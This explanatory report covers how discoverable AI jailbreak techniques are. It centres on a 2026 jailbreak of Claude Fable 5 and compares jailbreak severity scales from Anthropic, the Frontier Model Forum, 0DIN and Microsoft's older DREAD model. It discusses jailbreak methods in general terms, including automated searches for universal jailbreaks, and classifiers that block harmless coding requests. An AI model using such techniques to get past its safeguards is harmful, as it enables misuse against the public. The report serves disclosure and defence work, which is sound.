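# Discoverability of Jailbreak Techniques: How Fast a Model Vulnerability Becomes a Public Problem

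## What a jailbreak is and how software flaws are disclosed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that its safeguards fail. Most people know these models as chatbots or coding assistants, which reply to a request, or prompt, that the user types. Developers want their models to answer nearly everything but refuse a small set of requests, such as help with writing malware, and a jailbreak gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks are a single wording that happened to work, while others are techniques that anyone who learns them can reuse. The discoverability of a jailbreak technique is how easily someone who would misuse it can obtain it, either by finding it independently or by getting it from someone else.

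In June 2026, one report of a jailbreak took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government, having learned of their report, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and proposes a rating framework. Kumari's *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, describes another framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both frameworks include discoverability as a factor.

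### How developers protect a deployed model

Developers put several safeguards around a model, on the theory that an attacker who gets past one will run into another. Security engineers call this defense in depth. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) catalogs the controls that member companies were using or researching, with their known limits, and describes the field as nascent.

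The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This training may not cover every way of framing a request. Kumari notes that a model's replies also vary between attempts, so a prompt that fails once may succeed when a user repeats or alters it.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that work alongside the main model. They check what the user sends and what the model writes, and block the exchange when either looks harmful. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with, generated artificial examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This is the company's own figure, averaged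 over a test set of 10,000 prompts, and an average is weak evidence of how often a patient attacker who keeps changing approach would succeed.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and the developer chooses which mistakes to tolerate. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they block many that are probably harmless. It calls these harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the model is less useful to users when it refuses reasonable work.

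Access limits control who can use a model, or who can use it with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In 2025 Anthropic described a similar arrangement for its earlier models, in which staff checked each applicant's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security before letting them use a model without the usual output classifiers.

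Developers also look through past conversations for patterns of misuse, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. This monitoring comes too late to stop the first harmful reply, but it can show the developer that a technique is in circulation.

These layers act at different moments, so a jailbreak can defeat some of them and not others. A prompt might get the model to start a forbidden answer, which a classifier then cuts off. People then disagree about whether this counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. An outsider can't settle such a claim without knowing which safeguard failed and what the model did next.

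Anthropic classifies successful jailbreaks by scope. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests that are ambiguous or fall inside the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, works across a wide range of harmful requests without redesign. On June 30, Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor and said nobody had found a universal one. These are Anthropic's judgments about its own product. Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

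### Prompt, technique, weakness and output

Reports of jailbreaks often conflate four things: a single prompt, a reusable technique, the weakness the technique exploits, and the model's output. To see the difference, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and adds a safeguard to stop it from naming the murderer. A reader tries a few dozen wordings, and one of them gets the chatbot to reveal the name.

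The prompt is the exact text she typed, and the output is the murderer's name. If she works out why the prompt worked and can write new ones for any other novel in the catalog, she has a technique. The weakness is whatever in the chatbot makes the technique work. Perhaps the publisher trained it to refuse direct questions and little else.

The output, the weakness, the technique and the prompt can each be public while the others stay secret. The murderer's name may already be on a hundred fan sites, which makes the output nearly worthless but doesn't affect how easily a second reader could find the technique. Every engineer at the publisher may know that refusal training has gaps without any of them knowing how to exploit the gaps in this particular chatbot. The publisher can block the exact wording of the prompt within the hour, but people who understood how it worked can still write another.

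Discoverability is therefore a property of the technique, which an attacker needs, can pass to others, and can reuse on other questions. In practice, the line between prompt and technique blurs. A skilled reader can often infer the technique from a published prompt, so posting one prompt may give away much more than the answer to one question.

Anthropic made the same distinction in its draft severity scale, published in July 2026. It calls the technique a "recipe" and separately rates how easily an attacker can get the recipe and how much work it takes to use it.

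The Amazon report shows why the distinction matters. The technique was the researchers' way of prompting Fable 5. The output was a list of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. In its main defense, which concerned the output, Anthropic said that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak offered little capability gain, meaning little that an attacker could not already do with other tools. But that does not establish how hard the technique would have been for someone else to find. Microsoft's advice, which Kumari summarizes, is to judge an incident's severity by its consequences rather than by the technique alone, which also requires telling the two apart.

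### The vocabulary of software security

People who handle jailbreaks have borrowed most of their terms from software security, where arguments about publishing flaws go back decades. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. Researchers often write a small exploit, called a proof of concept, just to show that a flaw is real. A patch is an update that corrects the flaw, and whoever runs the software has to install it.

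Software security terms apply only loosely to jailbreaks. The weakness in a model corresponds to a vulnerability, and the prompt corresponds to an exploit. The technique is closest to knowing how to write exploits for a given flaw. A mitigation corresponds to a patch and is a change by the developer that makes a technique fail or work less often.

Security teams receive more reports than they can fix at once, so they score each one. The US non-profit FIRST maintains the standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) scores flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst starts with the Base metrics, which measure how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. These stay constant over time. Threat metrics then adjust the score for current conditions, lowering it if nobody has exploited the flaw and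 no exploit code or instructions are public. Environmental metrics adapt the score to a particular organization's systems, and Supplemental metrics add context without changing it. If an analyst has no Threat or Environmental information, the calculation uses worst-case values.

FIRST requires analysts to assume that the attacker already has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability, and they need not consider how anyone found it. A CVSS score therefore doesn't reflect how hard a flaw is to find, although it does reflect whether an exploit is publicly available. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for almost all known vulnerabilities. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists the severity bands for CVSS version 3 (Low up to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0) and warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk.

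CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes several schools of thought on disclosing a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including any proof of concept, and the vendor typically gets less than a day's warning or none. No disclosure means keeping everything private, sometimes because a contract requires it. Limited disclosure means announcing that a flaw exists but withholding details that would help an attacker build an exploit.

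CERT/CC favors coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, and the two agree on a date to publish together, usually leaving out some technical details. If they can't agree, the finder may resort to full disclosure. In a related practice, known by the older name "responsible disclosure", the finder sets the deadline and the vendor has to adapt. CERT/CC avoids that phrase because vendors call finders irresponsible for publishing before a patch exists, and finders call vendors irresponsible for taking so long to patch.

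CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among the parties not to publish until some future point. The Linux company Red Hat gives the usual reason, which is that if a finder publishes a severe flaw before a patch exists, attackers can exploit it while users have no defense. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says only "It depends" about the right length, but CERT/CC's norms call for a definite end date and a term of a few days to a few months, and they rule out using an embargo to delay publication indefinitely. An embargo is more likely to fail the longer it lasts and the more people know the secret.

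A bug bounty program pays outsiders to find and report flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners urge software suppliers to work with outside researchers, because a supplier's own testing may miss things. AI developers now run bounties for jailbreaks too. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Many software bounties impose similar terms. Unlike an embargo, this duty of secrecy has no end date. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI developers also set their timelines for fixes alone.

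### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore change it centrally, without users installing anything. CERT/CC notes the same advantage in other online services, whose operators can often fix a flaw quickly for most customers, whereas traditional software stays vulnerable on each machine until its owner applies the patch. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension, and it covered every user from the day the model returned. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

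Central control also deprives attackers of a source of information. They can sometimes build an exploit by studying a software patch, as Anthropic points out, and then use it on machines that haven't installed the patch. When a developer changes a hosted model, attackers have no patch to study and no outdated copies to attack. These advantages don't apply to models that people have downloaded and run themselves, because the developer can't update those copies.

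But jailbreaks are often harder to fix than software flaws. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a specific mistake in the code, whereas a jailbreak often reflects a general weakness, such as the gaps left by refusal training, that remains after one technique is blocked. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. Its draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term mitigation because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. Blocking a technique can also disrupt legitimate work. The classifier that stopped Amazon's technique also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

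CERT/CC ran into the same difficulty with an older kind of AI system. It issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard training method, are vulnerable to inputs crafted to make them misclassify. It then had trouble working out whom to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable products and nobody had a list of the companies that had. For a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer is the obvious party to notify, but a weakness that stems from common training methods may well exist in competitors' models too.

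In CERT/CC's simplest description of disclosure, discovering a flaw immediately divides the world into people who know about it and people who don't. At first, only one person may know. Others can find the flaw themselves or learn of it from someone who has, while the developer works on a mitigation that may fail. What determines whether the flaw stays private or is soon used by many people?

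## How the 2026 rating frameworks define discoverability

In June 2026, the US government had to judge how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, with no agreed way to measure it. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model three days after its release. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

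The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of that week. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the jailbreak before the controls took effect. His remark is second-hand, from web-9ja's blog post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, which credits it to a technology news site. CNAS says, more mildly, that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A developer with only a verbal description of a technique may struggle to reproduce it, let alone block it, so the government could have mistaken a slow fix for a refusal.

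Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same outputs, so Anthropic concluded that the technique had enabled only routine defensive work. The trade publication Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted it knew little about the specifics. Security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that the export controls harmed US cyber defense, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) endorsed her view that the episode was absurd. But Anthropic tested only the outputs in Amazon's report, so it could not rule out that someone else would have gotten something more dangerous with the same technique.

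Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new classifier, which sends requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when it detects Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 itself can still find the vulnerabilities, and that a classifier tuned to one known technique doesn't address undiscovered ones. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

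On June 18, Politico reported that the White House and Anthropic, which both wanted a rating scale before the next dispute, were discussing one. Officials wanted a common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is and when the government should step in, according to a summary on a finance blog, Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026). The White House has since discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details; the public frameworks come from the companies.

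### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined four scoring criteria on June 30 and published a fuller draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. Techzine noted that OpenAI was not on the list of partners.

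The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An analyst assigns a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes, two of which describe what the attacker gets. Capability gain, scored from 0 to 4, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. A jailbreak scores 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the model's output either matches an expert's work or speeds experts up significantly. The score drops if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expert judgment to pick out the parts that work. Breadth of capability gain is the number of targets or kinds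 of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

The other two axes concern how soon attackers could use the jailbreak. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. In the June outline, a technique scored low if it took skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it worked on the first or second try. Discoverability covers the earlier step of obtaining the technique.

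The Amazon case shows why Anthropic scores these separately. Techzine described the jailbreak as trivial, so other people could probably have found it easily. But according to Moussouris, the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into usable scripts. Another technique might take a specialist months to find but then work for anyone who pastes it in.

Anthropic's draft blurs the line between discoverability and ease of weaponization in one place. It says analysts should score ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the "recipe", but its explanation of that axis includes whether "reproducing or finding the technique" takes advanced skill with language models. An analyst who followed that explanation would count the difficulty of finding a technique under both axes.

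The analyst adds the four scores, and a table converts the total into a level. Nobody may lower the calculated level, but Anthropic may raise it if the rubric seems to understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has no near-term mitigation, becomes worse in combination with other open findings, or has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it gets CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. A zero for discoverability doesn't stop the scoring, so a jailbreak that attackers currently have no way to obtain still collects points on the other three axes, whereas one that everybody knows gets CJS-0 if it adds nothing to existing tools. Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety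 behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because any tutorial covers it.

Under these rules, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have received CJS-0 as well. If every weaker model could produce the same results, the jailbreak's capability gain was zero, and the analyst would have stopped before rating discoverability. That depends on accepting Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which a skeptical official would have questioned. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen where they disagreed, but not who was right.

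Anthropic also wrote the scale soon after a dispute in which it had argued that the jailbreak was minor. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers the four criteria a solid foundation but warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. It favors ownership by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and already has a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities at version 0.8. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of the scoring project.

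### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

After Anthropic's July draft, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, so the framework has its backing, but AI developers still control it. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the ratings before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* called the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal and speculated that Anthropic was involved in it.

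The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four measures. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, which is how serious the jailbreak is. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood, which is how easily someone could find the technique and turn it into an attack. Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical.

The Forum measures capability gain against existing models and tools, as Anthropic does, but it defines the top score differently. A jailbreak scores 3 if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards at all. For capability scope, a 3 means the technique works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack. For ease of deployment, a 0 means a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and a 3 means a novice can launch an automated attack with little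 effort.

Capability gain again matters most. Tom's Hardware describes it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a technique that is very easy to find should not get a high rating if it offers attackers nothing new. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful. A 0 means that developers should handle the problem through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

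A technique scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a very large amount of paid model use, special access such as a security tester's privileged account, or specialized infrastructure such as many servers. It scores 3 if anyone can look it up and use it.

### Finding a technique and getting it from someone else

Anthropic and the Forum each combine two quantities in one score. The first is rediscovery difficulty, meaning the time, money, skill and access someone needs to find a technique without being told about it. The second is availability, meaning how easily a person can get the technique from someone who already has it.

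Rediscovering a jailbreak technique takes some effort R, and getting it from someone else takes some effort A. An attacker will normally choose the easier route, so the effort required is the smaller of R and A. Publishing the technique brings A close to zero, so R no longer matters. Keeping it secret makes A very large, so the attacker has to rediscover it. Secrecy can therefore raise the effort required to R at most.

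Secrecy is much more useful for some techniques than for others. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same set of attacks against several leading models and reported the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a working universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5, while the same search on Fable 5 had found nothing after more than $14,200. If a researcher finds a Grok 4.5 jailbreak and tells nobody, an attacker can still find a similar one for about $58. Keeping a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 secret would help more, because an attacker could spend more than $14,200 without finding one.

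Those figures also show that R depends partly on what other people have already published, so publishing one technique can lower the cost of finding the next. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and someone starting without that literature would presumably have had to spend more.

The two frameworks treat availability and the effort needed for rediscovery differently. Under Anthropic's June outline, a technique would score low on discoverability if it required specialist knowledge, and high if it was already widely known and available online. The July draft added secrecy. A technique now scores 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. Mitchell also gives a middle step for techniques findable with standard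 red-team effort, meaning the ordinary work of specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, the Spanish hacker Chema Alonso interprets discoverability as a combination of who reported the technique, how they discovered it and how well known it is.

The July wording gives conflicting scores to a technique that is very easy to find but that only one trusted person has found so far. The technique qualifies for the full score because it might as well be public, and for 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The smaller-of-R-and-A rule would give it the full score, since an attacker could easily find it without the reporter's help, but the "and/or" in Anthropic's draft suggests 0.

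The Forum mostly avoids this conflict because its score of 0, according to Tom's Hardware, depends on how hard the technique is to find. A technique does not score 0 just because its reporter keeps it secret. An easy technique that only one person knows would score somewhere in the middle, since finding it takes no great expense but nobody can look it up.

A technique can be easy or hard to rediscover, and its availability can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Amazon's technique is a real example of two of them. At first only some companies and officials knew it, although CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, which would fit a technique that was easy to find. Within ten days of the export controls, press accounts had described how it worked. The other two examples in the table are hypothetical. The scores cover only discoverability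 and follow from the published descriptions. Neither organization has rated these cases.

| Rediscovery cost | Availability | Example | Anthropic's discoverability | The Forum's ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A specialist spends months and a great deal of money finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and tells only Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| High | High | Someone leaks the specialist's jailbreak to a public website | Full score | 3 |
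| Low | Low | Amazon's technique before the press described it | 0 for secrecy, or the full score for ease | Between 0 and 3 |
| Low | High | Amazon's technique after the press described it | Full score | 3 |

The two public cases receive the same scores, although they call for different responses. The leak of the specialist's jailbreak did real damage because it saved attackers months of work. The press accounts of Amazon's technique saved attackers very little effort. They also appeared while Fable 5 was offline, so nobody outside could have used the technique on it that week.

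The frameworks also measure the difficulty of finding a technique in different units. Anthropic counts specialist time, while the Forum counts money, access and infrastructure. A technique that is difficult to find by one measure is often difficult by the other, but not always. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 with an automated random search that no person steered. An unskilled attacker might break a better-protected model by running such a search at enormous expense. The technique would score 0 on the Forum's scale because of the expense, but it might score higher on Anthropic's because finding it didn't take months of specialist work.

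The two frameworks can also score a technique differently because of the tester's access. Suppose a tester whose account has some safeguards switched off finds a technique in an afternoon, and it also works on ordinary accounts. The public, who see only refusals, might never have found it. The Forum would score the technique 0 because finding it took a privileged account. Anthropic's published wording does not mention access, so the technique would score 0 only if the tester did not disclose it or if outsiders would have needed months of specialist work to find it.

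### One technique at three stages

An example shows how much discoverability can change a rating. A researcher spends four months, and a very large sum on model use, looking for a jailbreak, and finds a technique that gets a model to carry out several kinds of attack beyond what public tools allow. On Anthropic's scale, an analyst gives it 3 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 1 for ease of weaponization, for a total of 5 before discoverability. On the Forum's scale, the analyst gives it 2 for capability gain, 2 for scope and 1 for ease of deployment, which also makes 5. Assume that Anthropic's three discoverability steps are worth 0, 1 and 2 points.

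At first the researcher tells only the developer. Both scales give her technique 0 for discoverability, and both totals stay at 5. This score assumes she is the only person who has the technique. The developer can roughly check whether she has kept her promise, but it can't be sure that nobody else has spent four months on the same problem.

Then a colleague shares the technique in a private chat group with forty members. The published descriptions don't cover this case, where the technique is no longer confidential but isn't public either. Anthropic's middle step concerns how much work it takes to find a technique, and the leak has not changed that. Because of the "and/or", an analyst could leave the score at 0, since finding the technique still takes months of specialist work. A score of 1 is more natural, for a total of 6. On the Forum's scale, a 1 or a 2 seems reasonable, for a total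 of 6 or 7.

The right score also depends on which attacker the analyst has in mind. Anthropic asks how easily "a threat actor" can obtain the technique. If one of the forty members is a criminal, one threat actor already has it, though it is still hard to get for criminals outside the group. The score will be low if the analyst considers the typical attacker and high if they consider the best-placed one. This difference matters most when a single skilled group could do most of the damage. In such cases, analysts could raise the final level, which Anthropic allows when they think the rubric understates the risk.

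Finally, someone posts the technique on a public website. Discoverability rises to its maximum on both scales, which brings the total to 7 on Anthropic's and 8 on the Forum's. The model, the technique and the harm it can do have not changed since the researcher reported it.

The Forum's total rises by three points over the three stages and Anthropic's by two. The Forum gives ease of discovery the same range as capability gain, while Anthropic's three steps would give discoverability half the range of capability gain. The Forum's ratings aren't necessarily more sensitive to a leak, though, because capability gain caps them. Anthropic's level changes only if the total crosses into the next band, but each level represents a problem several times as serious as the one below, so a single point at the edge of a band could change how urgently a developer responds.

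### When other tools catch up

A jailbreak's rating can also change without a leak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, and scores it at different times. In December 2021, it assumes, no other tool or model could have found the flaw, so the jailbreak gives attackers a new capability and gets a high rating. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so jailbreaking a current model to find it would add no capability and would be rated CJS-0. The rating differs because the baseline, meaning what attackers can already do without the jailbreak, has changed.

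The example concerns the output of a jailbreak, not who knows the technique. The technique's rating would fall to CJS-0 even if the technique stayed secret.

The Frontier Model Forum uses a moving baseline too. As Tom's Hardware notes, a 0 in 2026 probably won't mean the same thing as a 0 in 2028. In an earlier report on cyber risk, the Forum made the related point that today's advanced capabilities may become common defensive practice. Anthropic uses a similar standard to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It regards finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if widely available models can't easily do so. As competitors release better models, some requests should therefore move from high-risk to low-risk, and some jailbreaks should lose their rating.

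Discoverability tends to rise over time, because people share techniques and a published technique can't be made secret again, while capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve. If the researcher's technique reaches the public website while the jailbroken model is still far ahead of other tools, attackers get something valuable. If it stays secret until ordinary models can do the same work, its capability gain is zero by the time anyone posts it, and it gets CJS-0 even though everyone can read it. A rating without a date is therefore hard to interpret, and developers would need to rescore a technique when it leaks and again when a strong new model comes out.

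### A score without discoverability

Developers and researchers can also rate jailbreaks without considering discoverability. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, uses a score from 0 to 10 that it calls JEF, after its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of AI companies whose models the technique works on, and BM is the share of individual models it works on. Retargetability (RT) is the share of forbidden subjects that someone can adapt the technique to. Fidelity (FD) is how fully the model's answers deliver the prohibited content. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven scoring attributes for measuring fidelity, which cover subjects such as illegal drugs and chemical and biological threats.

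0DIN's worked example gives a score of 6.95 to a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. The formula doesn't include who knows the technique or how hard it was to find, so the score would be the same whether one researcher had reported it privately or it had been on a public forum for a month.

0DIN also counts how many companies' models a technique works on, which Anthropic's four axes leave out. A technique that works on several gives attackers more targets, and one company's fix won't protect the others. The formula has no term for capability gain either. Fidelity measures how much prohibited content the model produces, so a technique can score high on fidelity even if attackers could have found the same content in a library. 0DIN uses the score to compare the reports it receives. Its staff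 would need other evidence to learn whether attackers already have a technique or would gain anything from it.

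## Whether discoverability belongs in a severity rating

0DIN leaves discoverability out of its severity score, while Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum include it in theirs. Software engineers faced the same choice in the early 2000s, when Microsoft scored flaws partly on how easily someone could find them. Some users of that system later always gave discoverability the maximum score, and others stopped using the system.

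The case for including discoverability begins with the premise that risk depends on how many people have a technique and would misuse it. A technique known only to one honest researcher does no harm until someone else gets it. OWASP's older method for rating ordinary software flaws uses the same idea. It defines risk as likelihood times impact, and likelihood covers both whether attackers will find a flaw and whether they will exploit it. The number of potential misusers is only a rough guide to risk, since one capable criminal group can do more damage than many amateurs.

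The second premise is that this number varies greatly between techniques. Anyone can copy a prompt from a public forum, but FAR.AI's costly search for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had found none. If every technique were equally easy to get, discoverability would add the same amount to every score and analysts could ignore it.

Finally, a developer can't block every technique at once, so the people who decide what to fix first need to know how far each one has spread. Officials considering export controls would also want to know whether a few researchers have a technique or everyone does.

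All three premises are plausible, but they only show that analysts should record discoverability somewhere. They don't show that analysts should combine it with potential harm in a single number, since a developer could just as well read the two on separate lines.

### What happened to DREAD

Microsoft's DREAD model scored a flaw on five factors: damage potential, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how much work it takes to launch), affected users and discoverability. LeBlanc (2007) recalls in *DREADful* that the model came out of a security campaign for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming software. In their book *Writing Secure Code*, he and his colleague Michael Howard told readers to score each factor from 1 to 10 and take the average.

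Microsoft also published a simpler version in Chapter 3 of a guide to web security (Meier, Mackman and colleagues, 2003), which rated each factor from 1 to 3. A flaw scored 3 for discoverability if published information explained the attack, and 1 if it was obscure and users were unlikely to work out the damage it could do. The analyst added the five scores, and a total of 12 or more meant High risk. In one example, an attacker steals login details by monitoring a network. That threat scored 12, including a 2 for discoverability. A 1 for discoverability would have lowered the rating to Medium.

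Some users gave every flaw the same discoverability score. Cogley, in *Keep the numbers meaningful in Security Reviews*, and the security vendor Cyral both report that *Writing Secure Code* advised always scoring it 10. Cogley says this was because of a belief that someone will find every flaw eventually. The advice is hard to reconcile with LeBlanc's own account, in which he tests the book's formula on a flaw with a discoverability of 1. It may have differed between editions.

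*Security/OSSA-Metrics*, a draft scoring guide for the free cloud computing system OpenStack, follows the same convention and sets discoverability to 10 "even for privately reported vulnerabilities". The score is the average of five factors, so the fixed 10 adds two points to every flaw's score without changing how the flaws rank.

Critics also objected on principle that a low discoverability score lowers a flaw's rating merely because the flaw is obscure. Engineers distrust security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, because attackers can learn at any time and the flaw will still be there. Cyral makes this objection and would account for any real difficulty under reproducibility and exploitability instead. But a team can measure obscurity without relying on it. LeBlanc advised taking no comfort from a low score and getting "really alarmed"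 by a high one.

Adam Shostack, who was responsible for threat modeling at Microsoft (listing what could go wrong with a design), had a more practical complaint. He argued in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that DREAD's scales had no definitions, so adding them up made a judgment look like a calculation. Teams could take advantage of this to lower a rating. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a 2019 mailing-list discussion, Shostack describes a company that treats any average of 8 or more as critical. Someone notices that a flaw is just over the line and asks whether its discoverability could be a 6 instead of a 7, and the request is hard to refuse because nobody has defined a 7.

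*The DREAD Pirates*, a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, adds that people tend to underestimate how easily others will find bugs in their own product. According to the post, DREAD was hard to use on flaws that outsiders reported, so Microsoft ended up with two ranking systems that repeatedly disagreed. It switched to a "bug bar", which sets a severity for each kind of flaw in advance. The University of Wisconsin course chapter *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) says instead that another Microsoft model, STRIDE, superseded DREAD. But STRIDE sorts threats into categories without scoring them, so it could not have replaced DREAD as a way to rank flaws. The chapter also says that various companies and government organizations still use DREAD.

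Discoverability was only one of DREAD's problems. All five factors lacked clear definitions, and Cogley's team dropped them all and scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 3 instead. Discoverability had the further problem that it could change overnight.

### Four objections

*The DREAD Pirates* describes a flaw whose discoverability rises from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday, after someone posts it to a public mailing list. Any rating that includes discoverability can go out of date this quickly. Defenders of the factor can answer that a rating should change when the facts do, and that capability gain changes too, as Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows. But capability gain usually falls, so an analyst who forgets to update it overstates the danger, while one who misses a leak understates it when the developer most needs to act.

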